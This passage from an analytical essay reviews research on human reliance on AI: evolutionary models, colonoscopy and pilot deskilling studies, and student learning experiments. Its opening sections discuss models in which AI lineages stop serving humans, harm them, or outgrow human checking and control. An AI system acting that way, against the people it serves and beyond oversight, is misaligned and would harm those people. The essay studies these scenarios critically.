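Selection can also reduce the AI's dependence on humans. An AI lineage does better to stop serving humans if spending the same resources on its own repair systems would restore more copies. Even if it doesn't invest in those systems, a growing AI population has to share a limited amount of human repair, so each copy gets less. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a bargaining model in which the gains from trade with humans go to zero as the AI's dependence on them ends.

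If the AI cannot restore itself at all, humans have some protection even when it harms them. As the human population falls, people make fewer repairs, failures reduce the AI population more, and the harm shrinks. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, such an AI population cannot drive humans to extinction, though it can still keep their population from growing. The wasp *A. tabida* has similar protection, because *Wolbachia* needs its eggs.

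### Why people may leave the checking to others

Humans can direct their help accurately only if someone checks how AI systems behave. In the terms used for microbes, this checking is a Black Queen function because it takes time and money, and if it makes AI systems more useful, people who never did any checking also benefit.

Lo and Zhao compare two types of people. Checkers direct their repairs towards aligned systems and pay for the effort. The others repair systems at random and pay nothing. The checkers' advantage in growth rate is

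κ × Λ × f × β − cT

where cT is what checking costs, f is the aligned share of AI behaviour, β is the benefit of that behaviour, and Λ is how strongly AI affects human life. The important quantity is κ, the proportion of the benefit that only checkers receive. If everyone benefits equally, κ is zero. Checkers then always grow more slowly by cT, and their share of the population falls towards zero.

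Checkers may disappear even if they keep some of the benefit for themselves. In the earlier example, with no self-repair by the AI, humans have to direct their help correctly more than 85.5 per cent of the time before selection favours any aligned behaviour. If everyone else chooses at random and is right half the time, more than 71 per cent of the population would have to be checkers, even if checkers never made a mistake. Below that level, checkers gain nothing from checking because there is no aligned behaviour to benefit from.

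Unlike helpers in the ocean, checkers cannot recover when they become rare, because checking becomes less valuable as fewer people do it. The remaining checkers then have even less reason to continue. A community can therefore lose all its checkers, even though everyone would be better off if enough people checked.

The model treats checking as an inherited trait that spreads or disappears according to how many descendants people leave. Checking would then disappear slowly. If it reduced growth by 1 per cent per generation and brought no private benefit, the ratio of checkers to others would take 69 generations to halve, or about 1,700 to 2,100 years. In reality people copy one another and employers cut budgets, so checking could disappear much faster. But a government can tax everyone and pay inspectors, which removes the disadvantage of doing the work. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their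 model leaves out such institutions. The model gives a good reason not to rely on volunteers, but it doesn't show that checking must disappear.

Selection may also favour some aligned behaviour, but less than humans need. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values for their model, with AI unable to restore itself and humans giving no other rewards. Selection favoured as much aligned behaviour as humans needed in only 2.4 per cent of the combinations. The ranges of values were illustrative, so this figure is not an estimate of the chance of human survival.

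### How many people would stay independent of AI

In an appendix, Lo and Zhao ask whether selection would preserve people who can manage without AI. Staying independent reduces a person's number of offspring by a proportion cH in normal times. With probability pH per human generation, AI fails so badly that only independent people have any offspring. If a proportion f of a population is independent, its long-run growth rate is

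pH log[f(1 − cH)] + (1 − pH) log(1 − cH f)

The first part describes generations with a failure and the second describes those without. The growth rate is highest where pH/f = (1 − pH)cH/(1 − cH f), which simplifies to

f = pH/cH

or 1 if that ratio is above 1. If independence reduces offspring by 30 per cent and AI fails in 6 per cent of generations, selection favours 20 per cent of people remaining independent. If AI becomes ten times as reliable, the figure falls to 2 per cent. It never reaches zero while any risk remains, because a population with no independent people would end at the first failure.

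The comparison of B with C leaves out this risk. Including it shows why reliable AI could be more dangerous to lose than unreliable AI. When failures are rare, people have less reason to stay prepared, so more of them are helpless when one happens.

A population may keep enough independent people to survive but too few to control AI. Lo and Zhao assume that people's ability to restrict harmful AI systems is proportional to the share of people who are independent. In their numerical example, at least 40 per cent must be independent for restrictions to favour obedient systems, even with perfect detection. If independence again reduces offspring by 30 per cent, selection maintains that share only when failures occur in at least 12 per cent of generations. If failures are rarer, selection preserves too few independent people, and individuals following their own interests would not make up the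 difference.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people who rely on AI leave no offspring in a failure. If they instead have a tenth of their normal number, the paper's general formula, with the earlier values of 30 and 6 per cent, gives about 4 per cent independent people rather than 20. If they have an eighth, it gives none. Failures that are serious but survivable might therefore preserve hardly any independence.

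The appendix also describes selection over human generations, while people lose skills within a single generation. The same reasoning could apply to firms, if those that pay for staff who can work without AI outlast their rivals in an outage. But such a firm has to survive while paying for those staff until the outage comes. Lo and Zhao say their parameters are difficult to estimate and describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, so the useful result is the ratio of risk to cost, not any particular percentage.

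### Whether humans and AI could become one unit

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider a much closer form of dependence. In a September 2025 opinion article in PNAS, they asked whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, a unit that natural selection favours or eliminates as a whole. Their main precedent is the complex cell, which began when one microbe came to live inside another. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises their suggestion that humans might become components of a larger unit coordinated by AI. They see people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions as an early sign of this, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). They imagine a future in which humans would supply reproduction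 and energy while AI would handle information.

Dependent partners become such a unit only if they also reproduce together and pass on the traits of the pair, as Rainey (2026) explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. *Prochlorococcus* cannot live at the surface without helpers, but its daughter cells do not inherit particular ones. *A. tabida* comes closer to forming such a unit, because a mother passes on *Wolbachia* with her eggs. Today's AI services resemble *Prochlorococcus*'s helpers, since a child does not inherit its parents' AI system and the company that provides it can supply anyone.

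That could change even if human genes stayed the same. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that copying the algorithms from parents' AI devices to their children's would be enough. If families with some human-AI combinations left more descendants than others, selection could act on the human and the AI together. The 2026 article describes a similar possibility for businesses. If a company's routines and knowledge became part of a portable AI system, people could copy that system into a new company, which would recruit its own staff. Market competition could favour the systems that produce the most successful copies, and people would keep their jobs if they fitted in with the routines.

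If humans and AI reproduced as a unit, selection would favor AI that kept its humans alive, but those humans might still have little control. Of the two microbes that formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey argues that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of independence led to more complex and stable forms of life. But the parts of a stable whole can have very little control, and people, unlike mitochondria, have interests of their own. This is speculation from precedent, and neither biologist claims that such a unit exists.

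## Endoscopists and pilots: trained skills that go unused

Some doctors and most airline pilots already work with machines that do part of their job. Many of them learned to do that part themselves first, so researchers can check whether their skill has declined. Skill loss through lack of use is usually called deskilling.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the patient's large bowel. One of the endoscopist's main tasks is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more bowel cancer. AI systems can now help by marking suspicious spots on the live video.

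*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI in colonoscopies performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. It then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers used past records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

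The comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the data are compatible with a loss of anywhere from about a twentieth to more than a third of the original rate.

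The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the endoscopists improved. The doctors still found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, so the decline was mainly in finding less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change. According to Fortune (2025), Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to over-reliance on AI.

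### Other explanations for the fall

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The flow of patients did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Doctors in a hurry miss more, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The total workload may have grown less than this, because the extra patients partly replaced screening patients, whom the study did not count. But people from the waiting list may also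 have had fewer adenomas to find.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, which made almost no difference to the result. They point out that the later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen if anything. However, the later patients were slightly younger, and the records gave no reason for the examination in 37 per cent of cases, so no adjustment could fully correct for differences in why patients were examined.

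The later examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those patients, compared with 28.4 per cent without AI a few months before. In an earlier randomised trial, the same AI system had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the original rate to about 34 per cent. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain why both later rates were low. The AI may also have helped less in routine work than in the trial, or the doctors may have become less careful even when it was on.

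Budzyń and colleagues also use these figures to question the many trials that compare examinations with and without AI during the same period. If regular use of AI makes doctors worse without it, such trials exaggerate its benefit. In the Polish data, detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in unaided examinations in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced, although the second difference may be due to chance. The 2.9-point difference measures how much the doctors now need AI. Measuring what they gained from it requires a comparison with their earlier performance, which nobody could make for the wasp *A. tabida*.

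### Lost ability or lost attention

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. In an eye-tracking experiment they cite, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy with AI, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. A doctor can start paying attention again the same day but needs practice to regain a lost ability.

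In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a more favourable possibility, that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills that doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. The Polish study recorded no improvement in other parts of the task, but it measured few things that would have revealed one.

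In their published reply, Budzyń and colleagues call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They also write that detection fell "once AI was withdrawn", which is misleading because the centres never withdrew it. The doctors switched between days with and without AI.

### Results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The researchers measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Because this rate requires no laboratory analysis, Norway's national registry uses it as a substitute for the adenoma rate.

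| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement mostly reflects a change in who performed the examinations, since three doctors with below-average rates did only 56 between them in the last phase. The improvement almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

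For the experienced doctors, the trial excludes a decline as large as the Polish study's central estimate, but not a smaller one. The confidence interval runs from about 23 per cent, which would be a fall, to about 31 per cent, which would be a rise. The doctors may also have done worse for a few days after losing the AI and then recovered, which an average over the months of the last phase could obscure. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary in this way, and that the Polish study detected it because the doctors there were still using AI on other days.

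The two studies together make lack of practice an unlikely cause of the Polish doctors' decline. Those doctors kept practising, doing 47 per cent of their later colonoscopies without AI, yet their unaided detection rate fell. The Norwegian doctors used AI in every colonoscopy counted in the trial's middle phase, and their unaided detection rate did not measurably fall. If lack of practice were the cause, it should have fallen more than the Polish doctors' rate. The results fit better with reduced attention on the AI-free days in Poland, or with a change in the patients. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied much on the AI, since it did not improve their detection rate.

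A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues had a design closer to the Polish one, because doctors used AI for some patients and not for others. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it followed 53 endoscopists for three years. Without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some deskilling.

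The detection rate may also not measure the right skill. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of patients examined without AI but only 0.7 per cent of those examined with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answer that these percentages represent only 31 and 16 cancers, which averaged two centimetres across. Doctors would be unlikely to overlook growths that large because of a distraction, so the groups of patients probably differed.

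Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The Norwegian trial makes a large and lasting loss of skill less likely for colonoscopy, at least after months of AI use.

### What pilots keep and what fades

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Autopilots and flight computers handle most of a normal flight, and according to Park and colleagues, many pilots fly by hand for 5 to 15 minutes per flight.

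In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Some lost track of the aircraft's position without a map display, and some were slow to work out the next step in the route or recognise a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

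This experiment is old and small, and it did not test the same pilots before they began to use automation. But it suggests that "manual flying" covers skills that fade at different rates. Pilots retain steering skills for years, but keeping a mental picture of the flight takes continual effort, which a screen showing the aircraft's position makes unnecessary.

Hand control declines too, though perhaps more slowly. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots with little recent practice, such as long-haul captains, were less precise than those with a lot. This is some evidence that practice helps, but long-haul captains also tend to be older, which may explain part of the difference. A stronger test would randomly assign pilots to different amounts of hand flying and compare them a year later.

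Aviation authorities have acted without waiting for such a test. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued safety alerts in 2013 and 2017 that encourage airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. In 2022 it added broader guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path, and the European Union's aviation safety agency has given similar advice. None of this advice sets a minimum number of hours of hand flying.

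Some practice is compulsory. To carry passengers, a US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and simulator take-offs and landings count. The FAA also requires airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and during departures and arrivals. These exercises cover emergencies that pilots almost never face on ordinary flights.

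Flying by hand on a quiet stretch mainly exercises the control skills that held up best in the 2014 experiment. To practise the skills that faded, a pilot would also have to switch off the map or plan the next steps without the flight computer, so an airline could follow the advice on hand flying and still leave those skills unused.

### A model in which delegation feeds on itself

Park and colleagues try to calculate how much practice is enough. Their equation for human capability, H, appeared earlier, with D as the share of work that people delegate to AI. A second equation determines how delegation changes:

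dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

Here K is the AI's capability, γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI's capability and their own, D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and δ is how strongly people copy one another. The factor D(1 − D) makes change slow when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

The two equations form a loop. As people delegate more, their capability falls, which widens the gap and encourages still more delegation.

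Copying strengthens the loop. In the paper's standard settings, γ and δ are both 0.5. If everyone delegates the same amount, delegation then grows whenever the AI's capability (K) plus the share of work delegated (D) is greater than human skill (H). If the AI's capability is 0.85 and people delegate 20 per cent of their work, the sum is 1.05, which is above the maximum H of 1. Delegation therefore keeps growing even if people are fully skilled and the AI is worse than they are, because everyone copies everyone else. The model doesn't let anyone decide to stop, as real hospitals and airlines can.

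A population that follows these equations ends up in one of two states, depending on where it starts. Either people keep all their capability and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and have no capability left. The independent state is stable as long as K is below 1, and the dependent state is always stable.

The threshold near 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps. Park and colleagues raised the AI's capability (K) from 0.50 to 0.99 and looked for where human capability dropped fastest. At K = 0.85, average human capability had already fallen to 0.594. When they varied their other assumptions one at a time, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

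The equations keep the independent state stable until the AI equals a fully skilled human, so they contain no threshold at 0.85. Collapse comes earlier in the simulations because random variation pushes people across the boundary between the two states. The simulated people also start with a capability of 0.8 and already delegate 10 per cent of their work, so different starting values could give a different threshold. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model and that nobody has observed it.

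### Recovery, failures and practice in the model

Park and colleagues describe the dependent state as nearly irreversible. If the AI vanished and people with no capability had to start again, the paper says they would need about 2,000 steps to regain half of it. That figure does not follow from the equation. With D at zero, a learning rate α of 0.05 and a beginner's allowance ε of 0.01, the time to reach H = 0.5 is

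t = [ln(0.51/0.5) − ln(0.01/1)] / (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 steps

The figure of 2,000 is 1/(αε), which assumes that people keep learning at a beginner's pace, but in the model learning speeds up as people improve. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same ε.

At full delegation and the standard forgetting rate of 0.03 per step, capability halves in about 23 steps, and regaining half from nothing takes about four times as long. This is a serious imbalance, but it does not support the paper's statement that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo. A profession could still take that long to recover if it lost all its teachers and records, but the equation gives no reason to expect it.

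In the model, unreliable AI also keeps people more capable. With K at 0.9 and an AI that never fails, capability settles at 0.127. If the AI is unavailable in 25 per cent of steps, capability settles at 0.346, or 2.7 times as high, because people have to do the work themselves during each failure. Lo and Zhao also found that rare failures leave people less prepared, but in their model this was due to selection between people rather than practice.

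The benefit leaves out the harm done during the failures. At a capability of 0.346, people would do the work badly a quarter of the time, which in medicine would hurt patients. Planned practice gives about the same result without the emergencies, since people can choose when to do it and have the AI ready if something goes wrong.

Park and colleagues simulated such practice with K at 0.9 and an AI that also failed in 5 per cent of steps:

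| Share of work that people must do without AI | Capability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

According to the paper's introduction, doing 20 per cent of tasks unaided preserves the majority of human capability, but in the simulation it preserves less than a third (0.305). The abstract's "92% more capability" is correct, but the comparison is with a very low figure, 0.159. To keep more than half, people would have to work without AI two days in five.

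One objection is that people can use the time they save to improve at something else, as van de Sande and colleagues suggest endoscopists may. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. People's overall capability rose slightly when the AI could do only one of the skills and they spent all their spare time on the other, but both skills collapsed when the AI could do both. The collapse depends on people having nothing else to improve at, so the result applies poorly to a narrow tool like polyp detection.

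### How well the evidence supports the model

For endoscopy, one of the four fields in which they estimated forgetting, Park and colleagues took the relative fall in detection, 21 per cent over 12 weeks, and calculated

β = −ln(1 − 0.21) / 12 ≈ 0.02 per week

The 21 per cent is correct, since 6.0 is 21 per cent of 28.4. But the paper wrongly says that the decline appeared "when the AI is removed" and that the doctors had used AI continuously for three months. They used it for about half of their patients, and it remained in place throughout.

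This affects the model more than a slip in wording normally would. The calculation leaves out learning, which is reasonable only if the doctors had stopped practising. Suppose the forgetting rate is really 0.037, to allow for AI use in only 53 per cent of examinations. The paper sets the learning rate at 1 for these fits. In the full equation, capability then settles where learning and forgetting balance:

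1 − H = (0.037 × 0.53) / (1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.04

So the model predicts a loss of about 4 per cent, not 21. If the Polish fall was real deskilling, it happened even though the endoscopists did almost half of the examinations unaided, so one unaided day in five probably would not be enough. If it was not deskilling, it cannot be used to estimate a forgetting rate. Either way, the study does not support the recommendation.

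The aviation figure has a different weakness. Park and colleagues report that 38 per cent of pilots failed basic tests of awareness and treat this as a 38 per cent loss of capability, but a small drop in average skill can greatly raise the failure rate. Suppose pilots need 70 points to pass a test, and their average score falls from 80 to 72 with a standard deviation of 6. The share who fail rises from about 5 to 37 per cent, although the average score has dropped by only a tenth. The paper also assumes that the loss took 240 months, its estimate of career-long exposure to autopilots.

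Park and colleagues also cite Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that pilots retain their motor skills well, but that study's subtitle says that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". For navigation, they convert a correlation between satellite navigation use and poorer spatial memory into a 30 per cent decline, without explaining how.

The paper reports that the forgetting rates differ by a factor of about 25, but this compares a rate per session with a rate per month. Per month, the endoscopy rate is about 0.09 and the aviation rate is 0.002, so these two alone differ by a factor of more than 40. The model also doesn't specify how long a simulated step is, so a hospital or an airline can't use its results to estimate how many years remain before a skill disappears.

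The model still has a plausible general mechanism but lacks evidence for the sudden threshold, the near-permanent loss and the amount of practice that would prevent them.

### The speed of loss and the cost of a reserve

Skills evidently fade at very different speeds, but researchers have measured few of them well. The Polish endoscopists' performance fell within three months, though the cause may have been changes in attention or different patients rather than lost skill. The pilots in the 2014 experiment could still fly by hand after years of limited practice, but they had become worse at navigating without a display.

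Less is known about recovery. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed about as well after losing the AI as before they had it, but the trial never tested them without AI during the middle phase, so it is unclear whether they recovered a skill or never lost it. A trial could settle this by testing unaided detection before, during and after regular use of AI, with patients assigned at random each time. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI.

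Practising without AI to maintain a skill can also mean missing more adenomas. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. Suppose a clinic does 200 of its 1,000 colonoscopies a year without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, the clinic would miss adenomas in about 16 patients a year that AI would have helped to find. With the Polish difference of 2.9 points, it would be about 6 patients.

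The risk to patients from practising without AI also depends on who practises. In Norway, AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors, so they could work without it at little risk to patients. For the less experienced doctors, AI raised the share of patients in whom they found polyps by 7.6 percentage points. These doctors have the most to learn from working without AI, but doing so also puts their patients at the most risk. Simulators avoid this conflict, as they do for pilots, provided that the skills practised on them carry over to real patients.

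Park and colleagues estimate, without giving a source, that people produce about 20 per cent less on a day without AI. One such day in a five-day week would reduce output by 4 per cent. In their model, preserving half of people's capability takes two days a week, which would reduce output by 8 per cent. Competitors who skipped the practice would avoid this loss, unless a rule made it compulsory for everyone, as the FAA does with simulator training for US airlines.

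## Students and programmers: skills that are never learned

The endoscopists and pilots learned their skills before machines took over part of the work, but a student who uses AI from the first lesson may never learn the skill.

Someone who never learned a skill is worse off without AI than someone who lost it, because people who lose a skill usually keep part of it and generally relearn it faster than they first learned it. Someone who never learned it is also less likely to notice that it is missing. A pilot who struggles to fly by hand remembers when it was easier, but a student who has only ever solved equations with AI has no such memory, and good marks on assisted homework suggest that nothing is wrong.

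Teachers can miss the gap too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams without it. Exams and assignments also differ in format, stakes and timing, so AI may not be the cause. Researchers cannot compare a student who never learned a skill with an earlier self, as they did with the Polish endoscopists, so they need a similar group that learns without AI.

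### High-school students in Turkey

Bastani and colleagues made such a comparison in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the journal PNAS published in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023.

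One group of students practised without AI. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
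| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The 17 per cent is a relative fall. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts it to 0.19 standard deviations and gives the standard deviation as 0.277. These figures imply that students without AI averaged about 31 marks out of 100, and those with GPT Base about 26.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Both groups had the same model, so the difference must come from how it helped them. The experiment cannot separate the effect of withholding answers from that of the teachers' hints, since GPT Tutor had both. If a school adopts such a tutor, students can still open an ordinary chatbot at home.

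GPT Tutor prevented the harm but did not improve learning. Its users did more than twice as well in practice as students without AI, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they did no better on the exam. Scores from assisted practice are therefore a poor measure of learning, even when the AI withholds answers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

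### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin tested 52 programmers, most with at least seven years of coding experience. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme. A finding that AI impairs learning does not obviously help Anthropic's sales, although the experiment's AI assistant used a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

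The programmers had to learn Trio, which none of them had used before. It is a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that ran alongside other functions, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had the AI assistant, which could write the complete solution on request. Afterwards they all took a 14-question quiz without AI.

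Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports average quiz scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without it. It also reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the loss of 0.74 standard deviations is far larger than the 0.19 in Turkey.

Programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it. The two-minute difference therefore probably understates how much time AI saved.

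Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or verify the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
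| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who asked for explanations scored about as well on the quiz as those without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more capable programmers may have asked better questions. Copying the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score.

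Unlike the Turkish students, these programmers partly noticed what they had missed. Those who had AI reported learning less, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Perhaps they noticed because they knew from experience what it is like to understand a library properly.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke observed that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. The experiment found no slowdown, and it measured knowledge of one library, Trio, minutes after the task. The programmers were also paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, and they didn't need Trio for a job. At work, people have more reason to learn, though they may face the same pressure to finish quickly.

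AI could also be hard to keep out of training. In two early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, even though the second pilot included explicit warnings.

### Experiments in which students learned as much or more

Contractor and Reyes found that AI improved learning. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use AI. Immediately afterwards, the students took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who got 56.3 per cent of the questions right.

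A week later, everyone took another test without AI. The students from the AI group still scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who scored 50.0 per cent. This smaller difference is less certain, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time if AI had no effect. Graders also preferred the essays that the AI group wrote unaided that week, though this result is similarly uncertain.

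Cheating explains part of the immediate gain. More students in the AI group admitted looking things up during the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody admitted it in the second session, and the supervisors saw no one do it.

Several differences could explain why this result conflicts with the programming experiment. The Middlebury tests covered facts and concepts, while the programmers' quiz also tested whether they could find faults in code. The students also mostly used AI as a tutor. Of those who used it, 61 per cent only asked for explanations or feedback, and 9 per cent only had it do the work. Those who only had it do the work wrote much better essays with AI, but their advantage disappeared a week later. There were only seven of them, however, so their results are weak evidence on their own.

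Other trials have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes reviewed 14 that compared students who had AI with students who didn't, on tests taken without it, and calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Bassner and colleagues found essentially no effect among 275 programming students in Munich, whether they used ChatGPT or a specially designed tutor. Franco and colleagues also found no clear effect among 572 students in Nottingham who studied Esperanto. Written advice on using AI to learn made those students paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

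In the largest of the 14 trials, the LearnLM Team assigned 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone either to ordinary teaching or to lessons that used a guided-learning feature of Google's Gemini half the time. After eight weeks, students in the AI classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unaided test. LearnLM is a Google project, so this evidence also comes from a company that supplies AI.

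Eight weeks is still short compared with the years it takes to learn a profession. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks after an AI-assisted exercise. They concluded that the exercise could improve initial understanding, but lasting learning depended on how later practice with AI was organised.

### What students do with the time they save

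The Middlebury experiment kept study time almost the same for both groups, but students at home can stop as soon as they finish the assignment. Contractor and Reyes therefore do not claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much time students could save before they learned less. Students without AI got about 31 per cent of the questions right before they studied and 50 per cent a week later, a gain of about 19 points. Those allowed AI gained about 23. If learning is proportional to study time, the AI group's advantage would disappear if they studied for about a sixth less time:

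1 − 19.4 / 23.3 ≈ 0.17

The tests before and after used different questions, so this is only an approximation.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) offers evidence that students save time in this way. It compares how students worked on online mathematics problems before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, students finished word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, more quickly when unsupervised, but not when supervised. They also remembered less in later supervised tests, including on questions that the system had assigned at random. But the researchers infer AI use from these patterns, and FutureEd notes that the working paper has not been peer reviewed.

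A study by Strömberg and colleagues of Chinese secondary students, which Contractor and Reyes cite, fits the same explanation. The loss in exam scores occurred mainly among the AI users who finished their homework fastest. Those who spent as long on it as students without AI did just as well in the exam. This comparison does not prove that rushing caused the loss, since less motivated students may both rush and learn less. But it suggests schools should pay attention to how long students work as well as which tool they use.

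### Whether some skills deserve to go

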